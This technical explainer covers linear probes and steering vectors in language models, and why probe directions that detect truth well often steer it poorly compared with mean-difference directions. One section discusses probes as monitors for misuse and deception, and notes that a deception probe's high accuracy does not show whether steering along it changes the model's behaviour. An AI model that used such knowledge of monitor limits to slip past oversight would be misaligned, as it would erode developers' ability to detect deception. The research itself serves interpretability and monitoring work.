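# Why the best-classifying probe direction is often not the best steering direction

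## What does it mean to detect a concept in a model's hidden states, and to steer with it?

A large language model processes text as vectors, long lists of numbers that change from layer to layer. Researchers read these vectors to detect whether a text has some property, such as truth, positive sentiment or harmful intent, and alter them while the model runs to steer what it writes. A single direction in the space of these vectors can be used for either job, but the direction that best detects a property is often not the best one for steering.

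In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave models a prompt with two statements about the meanings of Spanish words, each followed by the verdict TRUE or FALSE, and then a third statement whose verdict the model had to supply. Suppose a researcher has computed two directions for "this statement is true" from the same labelled examples. To detect truth, the researcher classifies statements by their scores along each direction. Direction A gives almost no errors, while direction B gives noticeably more. To steer, the researcher adds each direction to the model's vectors while the model processes a false statement. Adding A hardly changes the verdict, but adding B often flips it from FALSE to TRUE. Experiments on truthfulness have found this pattern, sometimes in milder forms. Understanding how it can arise requires knowing what the vectors are and what detection and steering each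 do with them.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Each part adds its output to the token's vector instead of overwriting it.

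*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's embedding and everything earlier layers have added. The paper describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and layers exchange information only through it. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear operation (a matrix multiplication, ignoring a rescaling step) and adds its output back through another. That output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

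The hidden state is the value of the residual stream for one token after one layer; many papers call it an activation. It may have hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Every later layer's computation depends on it, so a change made at layer 14 of a 32-layer model passes through the remaining layers before it reaches the output.

A model produces one hidden state per token at each layer, so a researcher has to choose which ones to read. Marks and Tegmark used the punctuation mark at the end of the statement. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used the last token of the text. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, scored every token and kept the highest score. These choices affect how well a direction appears to work, so they may contribute to disagreements between papers.

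### Why researchers treat concepts as directions

The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction is older than the transformer. In 2013, researchers noticed that in some models of word meaning, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman". This suggests that a single vector leads from male words to their female counterparts. The linear representation hypothesis is the more general claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states.

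The architecture makes the hypothesis somewhat plausible. Layers read from the residual stream by matrix multiplication, which is a set of dot products, so a later layer can use a single dot product to pick up a feature that lies along a direction. A space of d dimensions has at most d directions that are exactly at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly so. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) concludes from a formal analysis that the number of features a model can store may grow exponentially with its number of neurons, even if each feature must be recoverable by a linear operation. But the directions overlap a little, so the score for one feature picks up traces of others.

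In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because it allows for features that are not directions. Whether a feature appears linear also depends on how it is defined. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers did poorly at telling black pieces from white but very well at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of this kind to name its model, layer, feature and data. A claim about a "truth direction", for example, should be limited to the model, layer and kind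 of statement it was tested on.

### One vector, two operations

Let h be a hidden state and w a direction, both lists of d numbers. Detection computes the dot product

score = w·h,

which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A high score counts as evidence that the concept is present. Steering replaces the hidden state by

h + a·w,

where a is a number that sets the strength, and lets the remaining layers run on the altered state. A negative a pushes away from the concept.

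For example, in two dimensions, if h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the score is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Steering with a = 3 gives the new state (3.8, 3.4), whose score is 5. The score would rise by 3 for any h, because w has length 1. Steering along a probe's direction raises that probe's score by construction, even if the model's answer doesn't change, so the score can't show whether the steering worked.

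The quality of a detector depends on how the data are spread. It is a matter of where the hidden states of true and false statements lie along w, and how much the two groups overlap there. A researcher could save the hidden states to a file, delete every later layer of the model, and still fit and test a detector. Nobody could measure steering that way, because its effect depends on how the later layers respond. Write F(h) for the strength of the model's preference for TRUE over FALSE when the hidden state is h. For a small push,

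F(h + a·w) ≈ F(h) + a·(g·w),

where g, the gradient, lists how fast F changes as each entry of h changes. The labels that a detector learns from appear nowhere in this formula, and g appears nowhere in the fitting of a detector.

Detecting a concept and steering with it are still likely to be related. Training shaped the later layers to work on hidden states like these, so a direction along which true and false statements differ is a sensible first guess at a direction those layers respond to. Lee and colleagues make the same distinction in other terms. They separate the formation of a representation (whether the hidden state comes to contain a feature that a linear classifier can extract) from its use (whether the later computation relies on that feature to produce the output). In this report, "readout" means what an outside observer can decode from a hidden state, and "use" means what the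 model's later layers act on.

### Two ways to obtain a direction

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state as input. The usual linear kind is the logistic-regression probe. It converts the score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where b is a constant that shifts the threshold. A score of 0 with b = 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to make the average penalty on labelled examples as small as possible. The penalty, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. In the example it is 0.13 if the statement with score 2 is indeed true and 2.13 if it is false, so confident mistakes are expensive. Nothing in this procedure rewards w for pointing along the model's own representation of truth. Any regularity in the hidden states that helps with the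 sorting will do.

The alternative needs no optimiser. Average the hidden states of the examples with the concept, average those of the examples without it, and subtract:

mean difference = μ₁ − μ₀.

If the hidden states of true statements average (3, 1) and those of false statements average (1, 0), the mean difference is (2, 1). Adding this vector to a false statement's hidden state shifts it by the difference between the false average and the true average. The mean difference does not depend on how widely the examples of each class scatter around their average.

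The mean difference goes by several names. Marks and Tegmark call it the mass-mean direction, Wu and colleagues call it DiffMean, and other papers write "difference-in-means". Sadeghi and Becker point out that the vector used in contrastive activation addition, a popular steering method, is also the mean difference, except possibly for its length. Confusingly, Marks and Tegmark also use "mass-mean" for a classifier that corrects the score for covariance, the way examples within a class vary, so its scoring direction is no longer the plain mean difference.

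### How to measure each job

The common measure of detection is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly drawn example with the concept scores higher than a randomly drawn example without it. For example, ten true and ten false statements make 100 pairs, and if the true statement scores higher in 90 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that examples with the concept tend to score lower. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the length of w and the choice of threshold don't affect it.

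For steering, Marks and Tegmark used the normalised indirect effect. They recorded the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged it over false statements and over true ones, and asked how much of the gap between the two averages steering closes:

(steered false − unsteered false) / (unsteered true − unsteered false).

If false statements average −0.6, true statements average +0.6, and steering brings the false ones to 0, the effect is the shift of 0.6 divided by the gap of 1.2, or 0.5. A value of 0 means that steering did nothing, and a value of 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. A similar ratio measures steering from true to false. Values can exceed 1 when steering overshoots.

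This number depends on the size of the steering step, so comparing two directions requires a rule for setting that size. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that the probe scored the average false statement, once shifted, the same as the average true one. Under this rule, the step length is the length of the mean difference times the cosine of the angle between the probe direction and the mean difference. A probe direction 60 degrees from the mean difference therefore gets a step half as long as the mean difference. If it then changes the model's verdict less, the shorter step may be part of the reason.

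Comparing directions at equal lengths would not be fair either, since some disturb a model far more than others of the same length. Sadeghi and Becker instead compare directions at strengths that produce equal side effects, so that none scores better merely by disrupting the model more. To measure the side effects, they run the model on neutral sentences with and without steering and calculate how far its next-token predictions shift. They use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If a model gives two possible next words 0.5 each, and steering changes this to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.02 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A change to 0.9 and 0.1 gives about 0.51 nats. The control depends on the choice of neutral text, and Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that two directions with equal side effects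 on that text may still disrupt the task itself by different amounts.

### Why it matters which direction one has

Probes are attractive as monitors because they add little computation. The model already computes its hidden states, and a linear probe adds one dot product per token, whereas having a second model of similar size check every conversation could double the computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and the company now runs misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. Dishonesty is the other main target. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, lists auditing, monitoring and investigation after an incident as uses for a reliable lie detector, and tests activation probes among other candidates.

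A monitor that only has to raise an alarm does not need a direction that can steer the model. Its operator should want a high AUROC on realistic data, whether or not the model relies on the probe's direction. That reliance starts to matter when someone draws a further conclusion from the alarm, for instance that the model is acting on its own representation of the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a paper on probes for deception, limits its claim to what a probe can decode and makes no claim about what the model believes or uses.

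This matters even more when someone steers with the monitor's direction. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which helped to popularise this kind of work, treats reading and control as parts of one programme and presents better reading as a foundation for better control. Sadeghi and Becker cite its reading vector as an example of a probe direction that researchers reuse for steering, and they advise checking how well such a direction steers before relying on it. Suppose a developer subtracts a deception probe's direction from the hidden states and the model still deceives. Perhaps the later layers don't use that information at that depth, or perhaps they do, and steering with the mean difference at the same layer would have changed the behaviour. The developer can't determine which from the probe's AUROC, however high it is.

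## What did the first comparisons on truthfulness find?

In 2023, two studies compared probe directions with mean differences as ways to change how a language model handles truth. Both used Meta's LLaMA models, which newer models have surpassed, so the studies' numbers are mostly of historical interest. Later researchers still start from these comparisons, but sometimes remember them as more clear-cut than they were.

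### Steering through attention heads

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, give fewer false answers. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, for example, the model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Yet a probe could often tell true answers from false ones using the model's internal vectors. The probe's accuracy was 40 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the model's own answers, and they designed their method to close this gap.

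Li and colleagues steered individual attention heads. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and each head produces a short vector that the layer converts and adds to the residual stream. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. TruthfulQA supplies several true and several false answers per question, which gave Li and colleagues 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs. For every head, they took its vector at the last token of each pair, fitted a linear probe on four fifths of the pairs and measured the probe's accuracy on the rest. The probes for many heads did no better than chance, while the best, for a head in layer 14, reached 83.3%.

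Li and colleagues ranked the heads by probe accuracy and kept the top K. While the model wrote its answer, they replaced each selected head's vector x at every new token by

x + α·σ·θ,

where θ is the steering direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of the head's vectors along θ, and α sets the strength. If α is 15, the shift is 15 standard deviations. A search over settings led them to K = 48 and α = 15 for their main experiments.

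The probes therefore decided where to steer, but θ did not have to be the probe's weights. Li and colleagues also tried the mean difference, a random direction, and a direction from contrast-consistent search (CCS), which works from pairs of opposite answers without knowing which is true. The probe weights might seem the natural choice, because moving along them is the fastest way to raise the probe's estimate that an answer is true. The mean difference did better:

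| Direction | α | True and informative (%) | True (%) | Side effect (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 30.5 | 31.6 | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 32.3 | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 0.27 |

The main score multiplies a truthfulness score by an informativeness score, so a model can't do well by answering "I have no comment" to everything. Two versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned for grading scored the answers. Steering with the probe weights gained 4.3 points over no steering, and steering with the mean difference gained 11.8. A random direction gained less than a point even at 20 standard deviations, so a large disturbance of the selected heads is not enough to make the answers more truthful. The mean difference had a much smaller advantage when the model only had to rank ready-made answers, with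 28.8% correct against 27.0% for the probe weights and 25.7% without steering.

### Was it a fair comparison?

Steering along the mean difference also changed the model's next-token predictions more on ordinary web text. The Kullback-Leibler divergence was 0.27, compared with 0.06 for the probe weights. This may be partly because the strength of a shift was measured in standard deviations. A shift of 20 standard deviations is longer, in absolute terms, along a direction in which a head's vectors vary more.

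The comparison was fair to the probe in one respect, because Li and colleagues searched for the best steering strength α separately for each direction. The probe weights therefore didn't score lower just because their α was set too low. Li and colleagues also observed that the mean difference tolerated stronger steering better. The experiment shows which direction scored higher at its own best strength, but not which would score higher if both disturbed the model equally.

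A rough calculation suggests that the mean difference is still the better steering direction. For small shifts, the divergence grows with the square of the step, so halving the step would cut it from 0.27 to about 0.07, close to the divergence for the probe weights. If the gain in score also halved, it would be about 6 points, against 4.3 for the probe. But these shifts are not small, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Only a comparison at a fixed side effect, such as the one Sadeghi and Becker later ran, can show which direction is better.

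The amount of noise is also uncertain. Li and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.0495 over five runs for the mean difference's main score, in a column headed with a percent sign. This seems more likely to be a fraction, meaning about 5 percentage points, than a literal 0.0495 percentage points, since the divergence varied by 0.066 over the same runs. If so, the mean difference's lead of 7.5 points over the probe weights is only about one and a half standard deviations.

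Li and colleagues concluded that the direction most correlated with truth might not be the one that causes truthful text. Their method attracted attention mainly for its overall effect. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, it raised the main score from 32.5% to 65.1%, with a divergence of 0.61.

### A cleaner test with simple statements

TruthfulQA mixes truthfulness with misleading wording, popular belief and the model's tendency to commit to an answer. Marks and Tegmark wanted simple, unambiguous and uncontroversial statements. Critics had found that an earlier truth probe failed on sentences containing "not", which suggested it had picked up something merely correlated with truth.

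Marks and Tegmark's datasets therefore vary the topic and the logical form separately. One has 1,496 statements about cities, such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan", and another has the same statements with "not" added. Others compare numbers or translate Spanish words. For each city, they wrote one true and one false statement. They sampled the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so that a probe could not learn that statements ending in "China" tend to be true. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the 354 translation statements by hand and deleted ambiguous words.

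The steering test used the prompt with Spanish words and TRUE or FALSE verdicts. To find which hidden states affected the verdict, Marks and Tegmark first ran the model on the false statement that "uno" means "floor" and on the true statement that it means "one". They then swapped hidden states between the two runs, one at a time, and recorded how much the verdict changed. The hidden states with a strong effect were those at the changed word, at the end of the statement, and at the last token before the verdict. Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that the model stores the truth value of a finished statement at its end, so they added their directions there.

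They computed the directions from other datasets, such as the one about cities, and tested them on the Spanish translations. A direction that had captured only something about geography should have had little effect on the translations. In this respect the test was stricter than the one on TruthfulQA, where Li and colleagues computed and tested their directions on different questions from the same benchmark.

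Marks and Tegmark used a rule that made the steering step shorter the further a probe direction pointed away from the mean difference. Unlike Li and colleagues, they did not look for the best strength for each direction.

### The steering results

In the 2024 revision of the paper, mean-difference directions had much larger effects on LLaMA-2-13B than logistic regression directions, although both were computed from the same hidden states and labels for the city statements. The mean difference had a normalised indirect effect of 0.77 when pushing false statements towards TRUE and 0.90 when pushing true statements towards FALSE, compared with 0.13 and 0.19 for logistic regression.

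Some of this gap could come from the step rule. If the model responds equally, per unit of length, to both directions, the shorter step alone would explain 0.13 against 0.77 only if the probe direction lay about 80 degrees from the mean difference. Such an angle is plausible because hidden states in this model have 5,120 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart. The mean difference therefore had the larger effect under this rule, but the model may not be more sensitive to it per unit of length. This problem affects the study of TruthfulQA less, because that study tuned the strengths.

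An earlier version of the paper compared LLaMA-2-13B with the original LLaMA-13B. Its effects show how much the gap depended on the model and the training data:

| Training data and method | LLaMA-13B, false to true | LLaMA-13B, true to false | LLaMA-2-13B, false to true | LLaMA-2-13B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Cities, mean difference | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
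| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Cities and negations, mean difference | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations, CCS | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.84 |

The mean difference had the largest effect in every comparison here, but its lead varied widely. On LLaMA-13B with the city statements, it led by 0.20 when pushing towards TRUE and by more than 1 when pushing towards FALSE. The strongest intervention, with an effect of 1.41, changed the model's average verdict on true statements from TRUE with 77% probability to FALSE with 92%.

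Adding negated statements to the training data made both methods steer better. Marks and Tegmark attribute this to features that correlate with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in another. In a true statement like "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", the city and country are closely associated, but the same association makes the negated statement false. Training on both kinds of statement is less likely to produce a direction that tracks association instead of truth. For logistic regression on LLaMA-2-13B, the effect of pushing towards FALSE rose from 0.24 to 0.69. A probe's poor steering result may therefore partly reflect a narrow dataset.

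On LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model in the revised paper, the gap narrowed considerably. Logistic regression even beat the mean difference in three comparisons, all of which pushed true statements towards FALSE. Model size may not be the only reason, because the larger model may also process the test statements differently. In the 13B model, swapping hidden states at the end of a statement affected the verdict for both cities and translations. In the 70B model, Marks and Tegmark saw this effect for cities but not for Spanish translations, which were the statements they used to test steering. Their experiment therefore can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of where they steered.

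The mean-difference result has been replicated on the same model. *MURANO* (2026), which presents a software library for such experiments, repeated the intervention on LLaMA-2-13B with the direction from cities and their negations. It obtained 0.88 towards TRUE and 0.98 towards FALSE, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the revised paper. The replication did not steer with logistic regression, so it supports only the mean-difference result and not the comparison between the two methods.

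In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) found a similar gap in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. They asked models to label short sentences as literal or metaphorical and used the same measure of steering. With directions from sentences containing adjectives, pushing literal sentences towards "metaphoric" had an effect of 0.05 along the logistic regression direction and 0.47 along the mean-difference direction. On Gemma models, however, logistic regression had the larger effect in some comparisons.

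### Did the better steering direction classify worse?

Marks and Tegmark found that the mean difference classified less accurately than logistic regression on LLaMA-2-7B but about as accurately on the 13B and 70B models, as Bajwa and Poesio (2026) note in the related work section of *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. Bajwa and Poesio's introduction repeats a common but less accurate summary of the result as a trade-off, in which the mean difference steers better but classifies worse.

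The revised paper compared steering on the 13B and 70B models, where the classifiers were about equally accurate. The earlier version reported that the mean difference generalised better than logistic regression to other datasets. Neither version claims that better steering generally requires lower classification accuracy.

Small differences in accuracy would be weak evidence in any case. When *MURANO* recomputed 24 of the probe accuracies, at least one differed from the original by 10.5 percentage points, which could reverse the order of two probes only a few points apart. The two steering effects it recomputed were within 0.03 of the original values.

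The 13B results show that accuracy is a poor guide to steering. The two directions had similar accuracy, yet one had roughly five or six times the steering effect of the other. Marks and Tegmark offer a geometric explanation, in which logistic regression tilts its direction to compensate for other features that overlap with truth.

The study of TruthfulQA doesn't demonstrate a trade-off either. Its table compares the directions only as steering vectors and doesn't report how accurately the mean difference classifies. These two studies of LLaMA's truth judgements therefore found a weaker pattern than the example in which a highly accurate direction barely steers and a less accurate one steers well.

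### The direction from likely text

One result does not fit well with the idea that the mean difference steers well because it recovers the model's direction for truth. To rule out that their probes were only detecting text to which the model assigned high probability, Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 passages with no factual labels. Each passage ended with either the model's most likely token or its 100th most likely. They then used both methods to compute directions separating "likely" from "unlikely" text.

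Likely text can be false. For example, LLaMA-13B's top prediction after "China is not a country in" was "Asia", which makes the sentence false. Directions from the likely-text dataset accordingly did badly at classifying true and false statements. One would expect them to be poor at steering truth judgements too.

For logistic regression, that expectation held. In the earlier version of the paper, its direction from likely text had effects of only 0.05 and 0.06 on LLaMA-2-13B. But the mean difference from the same passages had effects of 0.68 towards TRUE and 0.59 towards FALSE. Marks and Tegmark described the effects from likely text as much smaller than those from true and false statements. That description fits logistic regression but fits the mean difference poorly, since its effect towards TRUE was 0.77 when computed from city statements. On this model, a mean difference for text likelihood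 steered truth judgements far better than a logistic-regression probe trained on true and false city statements.

In the revision, Marks and Tegmark left the reason open. One possibility is that the vector mixes a component that the later layers use for the verdict with many others that have little to do with it. Such a vector would classify badly, because every component contributes to the score and the irrelevant ones add noise. It could still work for steering if the irrelevant components have little effect on the later layers. This would explain how a vector can classify poorly and steer strongly, but not why likely text should contain the useful component.

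*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) reports a partly similar result for logical reasoning. The researchers computed one mean-difference vector for whether a model judges an argument valid and another for whether it judges a statement true. Adding either vector could change the model's judgements about the other concept. In the two models they examined most closely, the average cosine between the vectors was between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 would mean identical directions. The cosine between the validity vector and the vector for an unrelated concept, whether one word names a broader category than another, was at most 0.13. A mean-difference vector for one concept can evidently steer judgements about another when the two directions overlap.

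Likelihood and truth may overlap in LLaMA in a similar way. However, the models in the reasoning study chose between two verdicts in both tasks, so some of the overlap there could reflect a shared tendency towards a positive answer. The passages of likely text involved no verdict, which makes their effect on TRUE and FALSE harder to explain.

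## Why does the best classifier point away from the difference between the classes?

A logistic-regression probe and a mean difference computed from the same hidden states and labels can point in very different directions for two reasons, either of which can occur without the other. First, hidden states vary in many ways unrelated to the label, and a classifier makes fewer mistakes if its weights cancel some of that variation. This pulls its direction away from the mean difference even with unlimited data. Second, researchers often train probes on fewer examples than a hidden state has dimensions. Many directions then classify the training examples perfectly, so the labels alone don't determine which one training produces.

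### How a classifier cancels unrelated variation

True statements differ from one another in topic, length and grammar, so their hidden states scatter around their average. False statements scatter around their own average for the same reason. The within-class covariance matrix Σ describes this scatter. It is computed from the remainders left after subtracting the class average from each hidden state. Each entry of Σ corresponds to a pair of dimensions and is the product of the remainders in those dimensions, averaged over all examples. The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual dimensions, and the other entries show which dimensions tend to rise and fall together. Within a class, the score w·h has variance w·(Σw).

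A useful score has a wide gap between the two class averages compared with the scatter within each class. If Δ stands for the mean difference, the gap is w·Δ, and the best direction maximises

(w·Δ)² / (w·(Σw)).

The solution is easiest to see after a change of coordinates that Marks and Tegmark describe in an appendix. Whitening multiplies every hidden state by the matrix Σ^(−1/2). Afterwards, each class has a variance of 1 in every direction, and no two dimensions are correlated. Only the gap now matters, so the best direction is the one that joins the two whitened class averages, Σ^(−1/2)Δ. The score of a whitened state along it is

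(Σ^(−1/2)Δ)·(Σ^(−1/2)h) = (Σ^(−1)Δ)·h,

which means that the weights for the original hidden states are

w = Σ^(−1)Δ.

This is the Fisher discriminant, which Ronald Fisher introduced in a 1936 paper. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ shrinks the parts of the mean difference along directions of large scatter, relative to the parts along directions of little scatter. The discriminant points in the same direction as the mean difference only if the mean difference lies along a principal axis of the scatter.

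If the classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with the same covariance, the discriminant is the best classifier. At any point h, the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probability densities is w·h plus a constant, where w is the discriminant direction, because the quadratic terms cancel. No other score can then have a higher AUROC, as Sadeghi and Becker note. Logistic regression assumes this form for the log odds, so with unlimited data of this kind it finds the same direction, which Marks and Tegmark prove in another appendix. Real hidden states are not exactly Gaussian, so for them the discriminant only approximates the best classifier.

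### An example in two dimensions

Suppose hidden states have two dimensions. False statements average (0, 0) and true statements average (1, 0), so the mean difference is (1, 0). Within each class, both dimensions have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9. The covariance matrix therefore has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1), all divided by the determinant, 0.19. Multiplying the inverse by the mean difference gives (5.26, −4.74), which is proportional to (1, −0.9). This direction is about 42 degrees from the mean difference.

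To find the AUROC, draw one true and one false statement at random. On average, their scores differ by the gap between the classes, and this difference has twice the within-class variance. For Gaussian classes,

AUROC = Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Along (1, −0.9) the gap is 1, the same as along the mean difference. The variance, however, is 1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.81 = 0.19 instead of 1.

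| Direction | Gap | Standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Second dimension alone, (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fisher discriminant, (1, −0.9) | 1 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

The second dimension doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones on its own, but the best classifier gives it almost as much weight as the first because it measures the scatter. For example, a false statement at (1.5, 1.6) looks true on the first dimension alone, since 1.5 is above even the average for true statements. The high second value suggests that something unrelated to truth has raised both numbers. The discriminant corrects for this by subtracting 0.9 times the second value from the first. The resulting score, 1.5 − 0.9 × 1.6 = 0.06, is close to the average of 0 for false statements.

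Marks and Tegmark explain the tilt of their logistic-regression probes in much the same way. They suppose that a model represents truth along one direction and another feature along a second direction that is not at right angles to the first. The other feature varies equally among true and false statements, so it averages out of the mean difference, which recovers the truth direction. But scores along the truth direction still vary with the other feature, so logistic regression tilts its weights away from that direction to reduce this variation.

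The numbers above match this explanation exactly if truth lies along (1, 0), the other feature lies along (1, 1) and adds a variance of 0.9 to each dimension, and independent noise adds the remaining 0.1. The discriminant is then about 87 degrees from the other feature, so that feature barely affects its output. This kind of overlap should be common if models store more features than they have dimensions.

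This example assumes that the other feature is unrelated to the label. If true statements contained more of it on average, enough to add (0.5, 0.5) to their mean, the mean difference would be (1.5, 0.5), 18 degrees from the truth direction. Variation unrelated to the label averages out of the mean difference, but any systematic difference between the two sets of examples remains.

A tilt that corrects for covariance also fits only the data it came from, because the covariance among statements about cities may not match the covariance among statements about Spanish translations. So Marks and Tegmark corrected their mean-difference classifier for covariance when they tested it on held-out statements from its training dataset, and used the plain mean difference on every other dataset.

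### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers ran into the same problem before language models existed. They train linear classifiers on recordings from many channels, such as electrodes on the scalp, to tell what a person is doing or perceiving. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed why a channel with a large weight may not be near the activity in question, though many researchers assume it is.

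In the simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus a strong heartbeat, and a second channel records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1), even though the second channel contains no brain signal. In another example, the class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the covariance is chosen so that the best classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). The second channel gets twice the weight of the first, although on its own it has no information about the class. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, while the classifier's score has a correlation of 0.92.

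Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, because they extract a signal from the data. The pattern is a different vector, which lists how strongly the signal appears in each channel. In the second example, the filter is (1, 2) and the pattern is (1, 0). They say the filter belongs to a backward model, which computes the signal from the data, and the pattern to a forward model, which describes how the signal produces the data. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate should use the filter, because it has to decode the patient's brain state accurately. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern, because relying on the filter could lead to removing the wrong tissue.

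For a linear classifier, one vector can be computed from the other. The pattern is the covariance of the data times the weights, divided by the variance of the score. The covariance here is the total covariance, which includes the difference between the classes as well as the scatter within them. If a share π of the examples is true,

total covariance = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ,

where ΔΔᵀ is the matrix of all products of two entries of Δ. Sadeghi and Becker multiply this by the Fisher discriminant. The first term gives ΣΣ^(−1)Δ = Δ. The second gives Δ times a number. Their sum is therefore a multiple of Δ, so the pattern that belongs to the best filter is the mean difference. In the two-dimensional example with equally many true and false statements, the total covariance has rows (1.25, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Multiplied by (1, −0.9), it gives (0.44, 0), which again points along (1, 0).

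Brain researchers still use the conversion. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes* uses it to find which areas of the cortex contributed to a speech decoder's decisions, and *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it to classifiers of connections between brain regions.

For language models, the best direct measurement comes from Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had a model write out its reasoning step by step and saved its hidden states. They then copied each state into a second run, where the model had to answer the same question immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. Logistic-regression probes trained on the hidden states predicted this outcome with an average AUROC of 0.84 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

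Across 150 such probes (25 tasks, two models and three layers per model), the probe's pattern and the mean difference pointed in almost the same direction, with a median cosine of 0.99. The algebra guarantees this match for the exact Fisher discriminant, but these were ordinary probes fitted with a penalty to real hidden states, so the agreement is an empirical finding. The probe's weights pointed in a very different direction from its pattern, with a median cosine of 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees.

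Angles this large matter for the steering results on LLaMA-2-13B. If the probe direction there lay about 80 degrees from the mean difference, Marks and Tegmark's step rule alone could explain why the mean difference steered better. Mehrafarin and Konstas studied other models and another property, but their result suggests that probes in real models can lie nearly that far from the mean difference.

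The mean difference also matters for removing a concept from a hidden state. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues, which implies that if two classes have the same mean, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess. The mean difference is therefore the only single direction whose deletion hides the label from every linear probe. In the two-dimensional example, deleting (1, 0) leaves only the second dimension, which has an AUROC of 0.50. Deleting the discriminant's direction instead leaves the direction (0.9, 1), along which a new probe would still reach an AUROC of about 0.63.

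### Toy experiments with concept activation vectors

In image recognition, a direction that represents a concept is called a concept activation vector, and researchers usually take it from the weights of a linear classifier. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared these weights, or filters, with patterns. When a concept is either present or absent, its pattern reduces to the difference between the two class means. They first simulated points in two dimensions, where the concept shifts a point along the horizontal axis and everything else is noise.

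In one experiment they added noise along a line and rotated the line step by step. The mean difference stayed on the horizontal axis. The classifier's direction turned with the noise, except when the noise ran along one of the axes. Pahde and colleagues derive the direction with the least variance among those that keep the gap between the classes fixed. If the added noise has variance 1 and lies at an angle τ to the vertical axis, and there is background noise of variance σ² in both dimensions, that direction is (1, w₂) with

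w₂ = −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ).

With τ at 45 degrees and σ² at about 0.056, this gives (1, −0.9), the same direction as in the worked example.

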